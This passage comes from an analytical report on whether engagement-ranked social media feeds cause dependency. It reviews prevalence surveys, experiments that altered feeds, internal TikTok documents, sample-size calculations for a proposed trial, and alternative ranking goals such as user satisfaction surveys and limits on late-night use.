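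The WHO's classification also has a category for addictive behaviours it does not name. Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that problematic social media use may belong there. Doctors could then record the problem without waiting for a new diagnosis, but evidence about the specific features of such a disorder is still limited.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, goes further in a statement against European rules on addictive design, saying that social media addiction "cannot be diagnosed". No official criteria exist, but gaming disorder had none either until the WHO wrote them, so their absence does not show that nobody has the condition. Without official criteria, researchers must choose their own definition before they can count cases.

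### How common it is

The largest survey of adolescents, from the WHO's European office, covered nearly 280,000 young people aged 11, 13 and 15 in 44 countries and regions in 2022. It used the Social Media Disorder Scale, which has nine yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as failing to cut down, lying about use and neglecting other activities. Answering yes to six or more counted as problematic use.

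In 2019, Facebook researchers Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis published a survey of 20,000 American users. They counted people who reported both a lack of control and a serious effect on their sleep, work or relationships. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a much higher figure from the company's internal research, which covered compulsive use that affected sleep, work, parenting or relationships.

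| Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American Facebook users, published 2019 | Lack of control and serious harm | 3.1% |
| Chinese pupils aged 12–19, Luo and colleagues | Bergen score of 24 or more | 3.5% |
| Hungarian pupils, Bányai and colleagues | Highest-scoring of three groups | 4.5% |
| Pupils aged 11, 13 and 15, WHO Europe | Yes to six or more of nine questions | 11% |
| Facebook users, internal research reported in 2021 | Compulsive use affecting daily life | 12.5% |

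The two Facebook figures differ fourfold, although both come from the company's own researchers. Different populations and a looser definition probably explain much of the gap. Of Facebook's about 2.9 billion monthly users, 12.5 per cent was roughly 360 million people.

Estimates across the whole field also depend on how dependency is defined. When Cecilia Cheng and colleagues (2021) pooled surveys of about 35,000 people in 32 nations, their estimates ranged from 5 per cent under the strictest definitions to 25 per cent under the loosest. Changes over time are easier to interpret when the questions stay the same. The WHO figure rose from 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2022, although the pandemic in between may have changed both how adolescents used social media and how they felt about it.

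The surveys differ on which sex is more affected. In the WHO survey, 13 per cent of girls and 9 per cent of boys met the definition. In Luo and colleagues' survey, the figures were 2.2 per cent of girls and 4.9 per cent of boys. Justin Cheng and colleagues also found problematic use more common among men.

Few surveys follow the same people for long. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) tracked 4,285 American children from about the age of ten and found that nearly a third reported increasingly addictive use of social media from the age of 11. This figure counts children whose reported use became more addictive, which does not mean that all of them had become dependent.

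Some headline figures cover far more than feeds. In November 2026 researchers called for problematic internet use to be treated as a global health concern, but the term includes pornography, online shopping and "cyberchondria" (compulsively looking up illnesses), according to The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026).

Under stricter definitions, about 3 to 5 per cent of users report something close to dependency. Estimates above 10 per cent probably include many people whose problems are milder or come and go.

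### Reported time and logged time

Researchers also often ask people how long they spend on social media, and the answers are inaccurate. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) combined studies that compared people's reports of their digital media use with logs from their devices. The correlation was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 62 of every 100 people in the heavier-using half according to the logs would also be in the heavier-using half according to their own estimates, compared with 50 if they guessed at random.

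Sindhu Ernala and colleagues (2020) compared survey answers from about 50,000 Facebook users in 15 countries with the company's logs. People tended to overestimate how much time they spent on Facebook and underestimate how often they visited. Surveys may therefore miss much of people's habitual checking.

In Parry and colleagues' analysis, questionnaires on problematic use had a correlation of 0.25 with the logs, which was weaker than the correlation for estimates of time. The questionnaires can still be useful, because heavy use is not the same as dependency. *When time slows down* also concludes that total time alone is not a reliable sign of addiction.

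But the weak match undermines studies that take both measures from the same questionnaire. The at-risk pupils in Hungary reported 34 hours of social media a week, and the lowest-scoring group reported 21. Pupils who worry about their use may overestimate it, so the true gap could be smaller. Facebook's 2019 survey avoided this problem by linking answers to logs. People who reported problematic use spent more time on Facebook, especially at night. However, they spent a smaller share of that time in the news feed and a larger share looking at people's profiles. This is hard to explain if the ranked feed was the main thing they struggled to stop using.

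### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Many more people call themselves addicted than report the symptoms. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) describes a survey by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood of 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44. Eighteen per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, including 5 per cent who agreed substantially. Only 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

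Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is habit and that the news encourages people to mislabel it. In three years of American news, they counted 4,383 articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". In a separate group of 824 users, they prompted some to think of their own use as an addiction. Those users felt less in control of their use, and blamed both themselves and Instagram more. The label could prolong the problem it describes if people who feel less in control also try less hard to change, but feeling less in control may not affect how they behave.

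The 2 per cent is about eight people, so the true share among such users could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 4 per cent. It is also weak evidence about teenagers. Some of the other users who called themselves addicted may still have had a problem with compulsive use, but one whose symptoms were too mild to reach a cut-off.

Researchers who defend the concept reply that a condition can be rare and still be real. Most gamblers are not addicted either, yet psychiatrists recognise gambling disorder. The defenders' best evidence comes from clinics. *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* compared patients who had trouble with social media to patients who had trouble with games. It found no significant difference in how often the two groups met any of the nine American criteria or the four in the WHO's classification. Of the 81 social media patients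 who met the WHO's gaming criteria, 79 also met the American ones.

These results show that some patients have a problem with social media much like the one psychiatrists already diagnose in gamers. They are less convincing evidence of the shared "addictive mechanism" the study also suggests, because different causes can produce the same symptoms. For example, someone might use social media constantly because of depression, and improve once a doctor treated the depression.

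Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi as saying that "maybe addiction is the right word" for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious impairment, but not for the vast majority of users. This view fits most of the evidence above. Nesi adds that keeping the word for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable, because calling ordinary use an addiction shifts attention from app design to the diagnosis of individuals.

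### Measuring self-control by what people do

Economists can avoid the questionnaires by observing whether people restrict their own use when given the chance. Someone who is happy with an hour of Instagram a day has no reason to block it tomorrow. If people set limits that reduce their use, they must have expected to use the app more than they wanted to.

The "Digital Addiction" experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in which voluntary limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, applied this idea to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group could earn $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use of these apps, up to $150. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes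 less, so the payments had evidently weakened a habit.

Allcott and colleagues used these results in a mathematical model and concluded that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. A simplified version of the calculation gives a similar figure.

The 22-minute reduction measures the temptation that people foresaw and chose to block. Paying people $50 over three weeks to cut an hour a day works out at about $2.40 an hour, and it reduced use by 56 minutes a day. In proportion, a charge of a little under a dollar an hour would reduce use by 22 minutes, so temptation acts like a small subsidy of that amount for staying on.

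The next step allows for habit. Using an app less today makes people want it less later, so removing temptation for good would reduce use by more than the immediate effect. After the payments ended, the effect shrank from 19 minutes to 12, or by about a third. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the total would be:

56 + 19 + 12 + 7.6 + 4.8 + … ≈ 108

Each minute of direct reduction therefore leads to a long-run reduction of about 1.9 minutes (108 ÷ 56). Multiplying this by the 22 minutes gives 42 minutes a day, or 28 per cent of the roughly 153 minutes participants spent on these apps at the start. This is approximate, partly because the 22 minutes already include some of the weakening of habit. Participants also tended to underestimate how much they would use the apps, so the full model includes temptation they did not foresee and gives 48 minutes, or 31 per cent.

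The 31 per cent estimate treats the limit a person sets the day before as their true preference and their later wish to keep watching as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same choice when they favour system 2. The estimate also assumes that limits remove all the temptation people foresee. The true share is higher if participants set their limits too loosely or found ways round them, and lower if some set limits out of curiosity or to please the researchers, or moved to a laptop when their phone time ran out.

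The habit calculation projects a few weeks of fading effects indefinitely into the future. The participants had also volunteered for a study of phone use in the spring of 2020, when many people were stuck at home. A range of 20 to 40 per cent would be easier to defend than exactly 31 per cent. The experiment did not change how any feed was ranked, so it cannot show how much of the temptation came from ranking.

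Participants seemed to benefit. *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, says that people with limits or payments reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them less to procrastinate or escape anxiety. These are again self-reports, from people who knew they were in a study of phone use, but they suggest that participants did not much value the phone time they gave up.

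Allcott, Gentzkow and Song write in their policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026) that addiction "drives about one-third of social media use". They use the word as economists do, to mean habits combined with a lack of self-control, which need not involve distress or harm. Their figure is also a share of minutes, whereas Anderson and Wood's 2 per cent is a share of people. Someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps and would prefer to spend an hour and three quarters fits the economists' average almost exactly, but could still answer "very rarely" to most of the questions on the Bergen scale.

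## Does ranking make people dependent?

No published experiment has shown that engagement-based ranking makes people dependent on a feed. The closest to a direct test is a small trial in China.

### Trials that changed the feed

Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of impact mechanism and intervention measures on sleep quality*, recruited 60 students who slept badly, watched short videos for more than two hours a day and met the researchers' criteria for short-video addiction. They gave the students phones with short-video apps installed. Half the students, chosen at random, got apps that picked videos using signals such as their likes and viewing times. The other half got apps that recommended videos through shared-interest groups and social connections. The students were to watch from nine to ten each evening for two weeks.

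The students answered a 20-question addiction scale before and after, with totals from 20 to 100. The average rose from 38.4 to 41.2 in the personalised group and fell from 37.9 to 36.4 in the other. The gap between the groups widened by 4.3 points, or about a fifth of a point per question. That is large compared with the usual spread among these students. But an average near 40 means a typical answer of about 2 out of 5, so neither group reported severe symptoms. At the end, the personalised group was also sleeping 36 minutes less a night than the other.

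This is weak evidence about the effect of ranking because the groups used different apps, which may also have differed in design and in the videos available. The paper also describes the feeds inconsistently. It says that half of the personalised group's videos came from shared-interest groups and half from social connections, but it defines the other group's feed the same way. The students reported watching about three and a half hours a day in total, so most of their viewing was outside the assigned hour, perhaps on their usual feeds. The researchers also set the length of the evening session, so they could not test whether personalisation made it harder to stop watching.

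The kind of video seemed to matter more than the kind of recommendation. Students who watched entertainment scored 43.5 on the addiction scale, and those who watched science and education scored 34.7. Ranking might therefore affect dependency mainly by changing how much entertainment people see. Only 20 students watched each kind of video, however, and the paper says elsewhere that everyone saw an even mix.

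In *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, Zhu and Wang (2026) let students keep their usual apps but asked half of them to avoid personalised feeds for 14 days. On TikTok, they were to use only the tabs for friends and followed accounts. On YouTube, they relied on subscriptions and searches, with autoplay off. The analysis covers 200 students, who rated on a five-point scale how much their choices of content felt like their own.

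| Group | Start | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21, a week after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided personalised feeds | 3.65 | 3.28 | 3.92 | 3.72 |
| Kept usual feeds | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.65 | 3.63 |

Students who left personalised feeds felt less in charge of their choices after one week but slightly more in charge by day 14, when their gain was 0.22 points larger than the comparison group's. A one-week trial would have suggested the opposite effect. The students' daily reports fit this pattern, as anxiety about having to choose what to watch fell from an average of 3.8 out of 5 in the first week to 2.1 in the second.

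Zhu and Wang did not use a dependency scale, and feeling that your choices are your own is different from being able to stop. The students knew which group they were in, and those who followed the rules closely earned a bonus. The researchers also excluded 32 students who broke the rules or withdrew. People dependent on a personalised feed would probably find it especially hard to give up for two weeks, so the exclusions may have removed the students most relevant to the question.

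People's sense of control can also change without a matching change in screen time. For *SwitchTube* (2023), Lukoff, Rao and colleagues built an app for watching YouTube videos and tested it on 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. In random order, each person spent one week with a home page of recommendations and one with a home page that at first offered only a search box. In a third week, they could switch between the two.

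| Version | Sense of control (1 to 7) | Minutes in the week | Minutes per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations first | 4.1 | 117 | 6.6 |
| Search first | 5.0 | 145 | 10.6 |
| Free to switch | 5.4 | 107 | 9.1 |

When people saw recommendations first, they felt less in control but spent less time in the app. They also started more videos and gave up on more of them. A company that compared the two versions only by minutes spent would not have noticed that people felt less in control. The home page showed videos popular across the United States, so the trial tested the effect of putting recommendations first, not of personalising them. The search-first version also removed the related videos below the player.

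The loss of control matters because many people want to change what they watch on a feed rather than how long they spend on it. When Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, about half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. About a third of the goals people gave were about watching less, and about half were about watching different things.

The longest relevant experiment is the six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which did not measure dependency. Stray and colleagues asked participants how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives, and found no effect of the alternative rankings on the combined score.

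*TikTok and the Brain*, a master's thesis (Enders, 2026), varied personalisation for the same people over two visits. The results for decision-making were complicated and also involved how much people already used TikTok. This is a reason to measure earlier use in any larger trial, but it does not show whether personalisation weakens control.

### Does heavy use come before the symptoms?

Researchers who cannot change a feed can still follow people over time to see whether heavy use or distress comes first. Few studies of short video have done this. *Influencing factors of short-form video addiction among Chinese university students* (Zhan and Zhu, 2025) reviewed 28 studies. Of these, 26 measured people only once, one tested a mindfulness course, and one followed students over time.

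That study surveyed 331 students in Xi'an twice. Overuse of short video at the first survey predicted depression at the second, with a coefficient of 0.18. The coefficient for earlier depression predicting later overuse was 0.03, which could have been due to chance.

This makes it less likely that depression was driving the overuse among these students. A third factor could still explain why the overuse came first. For example, a student who fell behind in the autumn might start watching more videos right away and become depressed by spring. The study also took overuse as its starting point, so it provides no evidence on whether ranking caused the overuse.

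Studies of social media in general disagree about whether heavier use precedes depression or follows it. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children and found that when a child used social media more than was usual for that child, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use. Because the study compared children with themselves, fixed differences such as family background cannot explain the result. Taylor Heffer and colleagues (2019) followed about 1,700 Canadian adolescents and students and found that use did not predict later depression, but that depression predicted more frequent use among the adolescent girls.

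Short video may even improve some people's mood. In *Digital gratification*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) used a national Chinese survey that interviewed the same people every few years. After rural adults began watching short videos almost daily, their depression scores fell by about 0.05 standard deviations compared with those of other rural adults. The benefit faded after the first year, and city residents, who have more ways to spend their free time, saw none. The rural estimate is shaky because its reported standard error would put it just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

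A small average benefit is also compatible with serious harm to a few people. If 95 people in 100 improved by 0.1 standard deviations and the other five got worse by 0.9, the average would still improve by 0.05.

### Surveys about personalisation

The studies that follow people over time do not compare kinds of ranking, but some surveys measure how well people think their feed suits them. *Taming the endless scroll?*, a review of research on young people and short video, describes a poll of 96 people in which those who thought the recommendations more accurate reported more compulsive scrolling. In a survey of 659 Chinese adolescents, the quality of the app and how absorbed people became in it together explained more of the problematic use than enjoyment did.

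We would expect these results whether or not accurate recommendations caused compulsive use. Someone who watches 20-second videos for three hours a day gives the feed 540 responses to learn from, compared with 30 from someone who watches for ten minutes. People who watch a lot for any reason therefore tend to get more accurate feeds.

Suppose loneliness makes people watch more and become dependent, and the accuracy of their feed affects neither. Of 1,000 users, 200 are lonely. Among the lonely users, 20 per cent are dependent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. Because the lonely users watch more, 70 per cent of them find their feed accurate, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

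| Users | Find the feed accurate | Of whom dependent | Do not find it accurate | Of whom dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lonely | 140 | 28 | 60 | 12 |
| 800 others | 320 | 8 | 480 | 12 |
| All 1,000 | 460 | 36 (7.8%) | 540 | 24 (4.4%) |

A survey of these people would find dependency nearly twice as common among those with accurate feeds, even though making a feed less accurate would help none of them. Researchers can adjust for loneliness and time spent if they have measured both. But people report their own time inaccurately, and a similar adjustment failed even with Twitter's own records on notifications.

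Only three of the 28 studies in Zhan and Zhu's review examined platform features. One surveyed 664 students about their self-control, their needs and the platform, and another combined 183 questionnaires with ten interviews. The third, *The Impact of Bullying Victimization on Short Video Addiction in Adolescents*, was mainly about bullying and based its account of personalisation on earlier brain scans. None of the three changed what an app recommended, so they cannot support Zhan and Zhu's claim that personalised recommendation "significantly influences users' addiction". Another review, *Exercise-based interventions for problematic short-video use*, more cautiously concludes that the evidence on personalised recommendation and easy swiping "does not establish that these platform features cause impaired control".

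### Why brain activity is not dependency

The best-known of the brain scans come from an experiment by Su, Zhou and colleagues (2021). According to *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, it involved 30 TikTok users with an average age of about 24. In the scanner, they watched videos they had not seen before, some that TikTok had recommended to their own accounts and others that it recommends to new users.

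The personalised videos produced more activity in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine cells, and in parts of the default mode network, brain regions that are active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander. Because the same people watched both kinds of video, this is reasonable evidence that regular users' brains respond differently to videos chosen for them.

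The brain regions that responded to the personalised videos also respond to many things that people enjoy or find relevant to themselves, so their activity is not evidence of dependency. The personalised videos were presumably better suited to the viewers, and a favourite song might have a similar effect. To connect the response with dependency, researchers would have to scan people before they started using a feed and check whether those with the strongest responses later lost control of their use.

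*Research Insights on ‘Problematic Use of Short Video’* goes much further, saying that long-term activation of the ventral tegmental area can cause a desire for short videos and problematic use, but Su and colleagues did not follow anyone over the long term. Part of the response may come from watching videos of any kind. In an experiment in *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior*, clips put together at random activated similar brain areas to TikTok's suggestions.

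Su and colleagues found more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, an area often associated with self-control. A newer study seems to point the other way. Setionago (2026) reports in *Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds* that watching preferred short videos may briefly reduce activity in regions involved in self-control. If researchers can read both more and less activity there as a sign of dependency, brain scans alone cannot settle whether ranking makes people dependent.

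### TikTok's internal documents

Lawsuits have exposed some of what companies' staff concluded about compulsive use. The best-known passages come from Kentucky's badly redacted filing against TikTok, which journalists read in October 2024. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that TikTok found people form a habit after watching 260 videos. State investigators added that a user was then "likely to become addicted", and that this could take less than 35 minutes. According to Dawn (2024), the lawsuit attributed the addiction claim to TikTok's own research. OPB's account is more precise because it separates the company's finding about habit from the state's conclusion about addiction.

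The 35-minute figure assumes that each of the 260 videos lasts eight seconds, which is about as short as these videos get. At 20 seconds each, they would take nearly an hour and a half. Both times are far too short for dependency to form, since even simple daily habits took a typical volunteer in Lally's study 66 days. TikTok may have found that new users who reached 260 videos usually kept coming back. That would not show that the videos changed them, because people who like an app will both watch more and return more often.

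Other passages come closer to describing dependency. TikTok's research found that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects", including weaker memory, less empathy and more anxiety. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that an internal group called TikTank described compulsive use as "rampant". One executive wrote that children watched because the algorithm was so good, and worried about the effect on their sleep, their meals and their ability to look people in the eye. Dawn reports that a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent". Nebraska's attorney general had released similar extracts the month before, according to Legal Newsline's *Internal documents reveal TikTok’s awareness of addictive nature and ineffective safety tools* (2024).

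TikTok replied that the Kentucky complaint picked out misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. It also pointed to safeguards such as default time limits for teenagers.

The documents are good evidence that some TikTok staff thought compulsive use was common and harmful, and that at least one of them credited the ranking with keeping children watching. They are weaker evidence that the staff were right about the cause. The word "rampant" doesn't establish how common compulsive use was, and TikTok's correlation between compulsive use and poor mental health has the same weakness as the academic surveys. Lawyers also chose the extracts to support their case. None of the published passages describes a test in which TikTok changed its ranking and then measured compulsive use.

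### The missing experiment

To test properly whether engagement ranking makes people dependent, a platform would randomly assign users to one of two feeds for at least six months. One feed would rank posts by predicted engagement. The other would rank the same pool of posts equally well for something else, such as whether people later said the visit had been worthwhile. The platform would log time on every device and ask both groups about loss of control, distress and harm at the start, after three months and at the end.

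It would also record attempts to cut down, such as setting a time limit and overriding it, or deleting the app and reinstalling it. If ranking for engagement weakens control, people whose feeds are ranked that way should try to cut down more often and fail more often, even if both groups spend the same time on the app.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 5 per cent of users would be dependent with the ordinary ranking and 4 per cent with the alternative. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

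people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The experiment would therefore need about 13,500 people to complete it, assuming an error-free questionnaire. Errors in real questionnaires make the two groups look more alike. The table applies the same formula to the error rates of two tests described earlier, and to a larger effect.

| True fall in dependency | Questionnaire | People per group |
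|---|---|---|
| 5% to 4% | No errors | 6,700 |
| 5% to 4% | Finds 96% of cases, wrongly flags 0.9% of others (the Chinese cut-off of 24) | 8,500 |
| 5% to 4% | Finds 80.5% of cases, wrongly flags 17.6% of others (the test that Bányai and colleagues cite) | 64,000 |
| 5% to 2.5% | No errors | 900 |

Comparing average scores would take fewer people, about 1,600 per group to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. But the average could fall because many people with mild symptoms improved a little, while dependent people stayed the same.

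Participants also drop out. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 16,823 people completed the first survey and 3,739 (22 per cent) completed the last. At that rate, researchers would have to enrol about 61,000 people to finish with 13,500. If dependent people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison would be biased however many people enrolled.

Few academics could recruit 61,000 people and control their feeds on every device, but a large platform could. TikTok kept 15 million Americans on its older ranking. If one in a thousand of them had answered a questionnaire about control and harm, along with an equal number of people on the newer version, TikTok would have had 15,000 answers from each group, more than twice the 6,700 needed.

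## Can feeds be ranked for something other than engagement?

An experiment on whether engagement-based ranking makes people dependent would need to compare it with a ranking that has a different goal. That ranking could order posts by what users say they want, by how satisfied they are with each video, or by how they feel over several weeks. Platforms have already run some of these on live feeds, while others exist only in simulations.

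### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues checked whether Twitter's ranking gave people the posts they said they wanted. They published the audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They recruited 806 American users, who could take part up to four times over two weeks. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown the user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

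Users rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a tweet from the middle of a group of 100 up about two places. They rated political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Of the ranked political tweets, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues consider the small overall preference notable because earlier research found that Twitter's ranking greatly affected how long people stayed.

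The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. A "yes" scored 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference might therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them. Twitter's ranking had instead shown people more from the other side, which supplied 16 per cent of its political tweets, against 11 per cent in the chronological feed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely solved the problem and satisfied users' stated preferences just as well.

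A platform could not copy this exercise exactly, because it would have to predict most of the answers the researchers already had. It would also have far more than 20 posts to choose from, so it might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so its effect on time spent is unknown. A person could also say yes to each of 200 tweets and still regret spending the evening reading them.

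### Adding survey answers to the score

A platform can treat a survey answer like any other behaviour. It asks a few users about a video, trains a model to predict the answers and adds the predictions to the scoring formula. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe TikTok's version:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each survey answer) + score from likes, follows and other behaviour

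TikTok asks people in one survey whether they liked a video, and in another whether it is suitable for the platform. A negative weight on the answer "I don't like it" lowers the ranking of videos the user would probably reject.

Survey answers are scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and that users respond to fewer than 2 per cent of the surveys. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who sees 400 videos a day would answer at most once every 25 days. To stop the far more plentiful data on behaviour from outweighing these answers, Kuaishou's engineers train a separate part of the model on them and use what it learns to adjust the main ranking slightly.

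The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose TikTok shows 10,000 surveys in the afternoon and 10,000 after midnight. In the afternoon, 2 per cent of people answer and 80 per cent are satisfied. After midnight, 0.5 per cent answer and 40 per cent are satisfied. Of the 250 answers, 180 (72 per cent) are positive, although only 60 per cent of all viewers are satisfied. Yu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer by the predicted chance of getting one. Each afternoon answer then counts 50 times and each night answer 200 times, which gives the true 60 per cent. The correction fails if people who are too absorbed to answer feel differently from otherwise similar people who do.

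Kuaishou asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" In a seven-day test on two feeds, training the system on the answers raised the satisfaction rate by 0.5 to 0.9 per cent and time in the app by 0.34 to 0.40 per cent, or about half a minute on 128 minutes of daily use. More satisfying videos can lengthen use, which is little help to someone who wants to watch less. The engineers count the extra time as a success, and *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which tests a refinement of this system, lists time in the app among its "user satisfaction metrics".

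The wording of the question matters a great deal. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questions on a large video feed, with around 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries, and measured how much the answers to each question helped a model predict whether the person would return the next day.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
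|---|---|
| Past behaviour only | 78.0% |
| Past behaviour and "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Past behaviour and how well the video matched the person's interests | 78.2% |
| Past behaviour and how likely the person was to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

The "worth your time" question comes closest of the three to measuring regret, and it did not improve predictions of whether users would return. A company that wants retention will therefore prefer the question about returning. But someone who opens the app compulsively could truthfully say they are very likely to return and the video was not worth their time at all. Ranking by the first answer would show them more such videos.

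A gain of five percentage points from a single answer is surprisingly large, and the paper's statistics contain at least one mistake. It gives the correlation between the return and "worth your time" questions as 0.63, which is outside its own plausible range of 0.71 to 0.75.

Surveys would be harder for creators to game than likes, because creators cannot choose who is surveyed. A model's predictions of survey answers are easier to influence. In Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the model that predicts how well a video matches someone's interests uses the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. A creator who finds a way to raise predicted likes or viewing time may therefore also raise predicted interest.

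### Counting viewing time for less

A platform can lower the weight on viewing time without collecting new data. Under X's August 2026 weights, cutting that weight by a sixth would rank the holiday photo above the axe video. But lowering it gives every other behaviour more influence, and creators will adapt, as they did when Facebook weighted comments heavily.

A platform can instead count only the time that viewers value. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and Cristos Goodrow wrote in 2021 that it counts time as "valued watch time" only if the viewer gives four or five stars. Suppose a model predicts that 90 per cent of viewers would rate the holiday photo that highly, but only 20 per cent would for the axe video. Multiplying these shares by the expected viewing time in seconds gives the photo a score of 7.2 (0.9 × 8) and the video 6 (0.2 × 30), so the photo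 ranks higher even though people look at it for about a quarter as long.

In January 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had reduced time on the platform by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. That is around two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion or so daily users. Facebook's revenue for the previous quarter was still 47 per cent higher than a year earlier, mostly because advertisers paid more per ad. The company did not publish the tests behind the 50-million-hour figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from ranking, or whether it lasted.

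### Penalties for regret

A penalty for regret would lower the score of videos that people later wish they had not watched. TikTok does something similar with negative survey answers. After it launched this change, reports of videos fell by 1.75 per cent and dislikes by 2.57 per cent. But disliking a video is different from regretting a visit, and people can regret a visit even if they liked the videos. Dislikes would also fall if a company made the dislike button harder to find.

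Failed attempts to cut down would be better signs of regret, as would a survey answer the next morning that last night's session went on too long. The tests at TikTok, Kuaishou and Meta used neither. Such signs are hard to learn from because they concern a whole session. If a user regrets an evening of 200 videos, the system has to work out which of them kept her watching. It could assign each video an equal share of the regret and look for videos that recur in regretted sessions, but this would take a very large number of answers.

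### Limits on late-night use

Engineers could also keep engagement as the goal but limit how much late-night use the ranking may produce. A standard way to do this is to subtract a penalty:

score = predicted engagement − λ × predicted further minutes of use tonight

The engineers raise λ until average late-night use falls to the limit. Suppose that at one in the morning, video P has a predicted engagement of 0.40 and would probably lead to 20 more minutes of viewing, while video Q has 0.30 and would probably lead to 5. P ranks first when λ is 0, but when λ is 0.01, Q scores 0.25 and P scores 0.20, so the feed shows Q, after which the user is more likely to go to bed. Reinforcement-learning systems already predict later viewing in order to increase it, so the data are available.

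However, a ranking system could meet a limit on average use by reducing use among the people who find it easiest to leave. The heaviest users might stay as long as before, so the limit would have to apply to each person. Even then, people could leave one app and open another.

A Chinese platform tried a simpler intervention, which had the opposite of the intended effect. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this tenth with 100,000 others.

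During that week, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender. In their account, the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The reminders produced new responses, which the system learned from, and the feed became more appealing. After the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9 per cent and the share about celebrity entertainment by 0.6 per cent, while the share about books fell by 2.4 per cent. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not affect directly, stayed the same.

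The experiment is good evidence that the campaign increased use, because the platform assigned users at random. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers saw what the system recommended but not how its model changed. The time of day is one of the system's inputs, so people who stayed up later for any reason would have received more of whatever it recommends at night. The size of the effect is also puzzling. Only 18 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others, so if the reminders caused the whole difference, a single video of under 30 seconds must have nearly doubled late-night use among the people it reached.

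Whatever the mechanism, a platform that inserts wellbeing messages into a feed should measure use after the messages stop. It could also exclude responses to the messages from the training log. The result is not evidence against directly penalising late-night minutes, which this platform did not try.

### Wellbeing as a reward

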